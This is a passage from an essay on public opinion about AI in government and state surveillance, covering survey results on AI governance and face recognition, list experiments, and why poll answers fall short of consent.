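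East Germans had other reasons to reject their government, including low living standards and a wall that stopped them from leaving, so the case does not show that people always reject surveillance. East Germany and London both used undercover agents against political groups, but Londoners had a parliament that could investigate Popay in public and newspapers that could report it. East Germans could not read their files until the state collapsed.

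### What people say about AI in government

The best-known poll on rule by AI, IE University's 2021 *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, found 51 per cent support in Europe, but the question was narrower than the title suggests. According to NBC Washington, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Someone who wanted a smaller parliament in which AI held a few seats could therefore say yes. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of respondents in the UK and 60 per cent in the United States were opposed.

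IE University in Spain has asked other questions in the same series. In 2019 it asked about AI making important decisions about how a country is run, according to its *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*. Its *European Tech Insights 2024* covers 3,006 adults in ten countries, and its *European Tech Insights 2025* covers 3,010. The results depend heavily on what the question offers respondents.

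| Year | What people could choose | Europeans who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI making important national decisions | About 25% |
| 2021 | AI taking some seats in parliament | 51% |
| 2024 | An AI app voting on their behalf | 21% |
| 2025 | A flawless AI boss instead of a human one who makes mistakes | 10% |

The countries and questions changed, so these figures do not show a trend. None of the later surveys repeated the question about parliament, but people still cite the 2021 result. Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at the university, cited it in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). He also discusses the physicist César Hidalgo's more radical proposal to replace politicians with AI agents. Each citizen would give an agent her political preferences, and the agents would negotiate the laws. Lechterman objects that the experts who designed the algorithms would have the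 real power, and that people would probably have to elect these experts, which would bring representatives back.

A more detailed 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, covering 1,103 people in 69 countries, suggests that people would much rather get help from AI than be ruled by it. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided, and only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decided for them. 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people. Yet 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

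These answers are consistent if people distinguish competence from authority, as Estlund does when he denies that expertise makes someone the boss. Some may also have a low opinion of politicians. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of participants in its 2025 surveys trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. But CIP recruits participants online, and two-thirds in the 2026 survey were under 35, so it does not claim that its samples represent any country's population.

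Governments have not convinced most people that they would use AI well. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of people's confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment. The survey covered the organisation's member countries, most of which are wealthy democracies. The largest group, 35 per cent, was confident of none of the outcomes. More people were confident that services would be better tailored (43 per cent) than that personal data would be protected (32 per cent). They were almost evenly divided on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37 per cent confident and 36 per cent not.

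Most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately. Two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May 2026 thought it probably or certainly would not, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). In a poll that October, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

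Face recognition gets more support, at least in some surveys. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed internet users in China, Germany, the UK and the United States. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*, about 6,500 people took part, and the technology was accepted by 67 per cent of respondents in China, 47 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany. But when IE University asked in 2024 whether the police and military should use AI to support their operations, with face recognition as an example, 76 per cent of Germans said yes. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differed. Kostka and her colleagues asked about the technology itself, while IE University named a purpose that many people support and did not mention limits or mistakes. IE University also discarded "don't know" answers, which makes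 opinion look firmer than it is.

### What a survey can show about consent

A good survey measures perceived legitimacy and can expose a government that exaggerates its support. It can also identify people who are missed when only the majority view is reported. Kostka (2023), in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts*, argues that research showing wide acceptance of state surveillance had overlooked a small but significant group who doubt such technologies. The fourth condition of the test protects these people.

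Fear can distort survey answers, but researchers can reduce its effect, for example with a list experiment. Half the participants see several harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with one sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has revealed an opinion on it. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in the list experiments. Fear may also inflate support for surveillance in Chinese polls and Bukele's approval ratings in El Salvador.

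Greater anonymity can help show what people think, but not how they came to think it. In Birch, even a perfect list experiment might find 90 per cent approval, because the authority had chosen what everyone read. Researchers could test the effect of this control by comparing people who had used foreign news with people who had not, or by giving some participants the strongest arguments on each side and seeing whether their answers changed. If approval fell sharply, it probably depended on ignorance. If it held up, the authority would have better evidence of acceptance, though people would still need a way to withdraw their approval.

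Even an honest and well-informed answer to a pollster is not consent. The person answering has not agreed to be bound, usually cannot set any conditions, and may never hear what the government did with her answer. In IE University's 2024 survey, 86.5 per cent of Europeans wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for services such as welfare, tax returns and parole. But 60.9 per cent did not know whether their government was already using AI to deliver public services, so they cannot have agreed to it.
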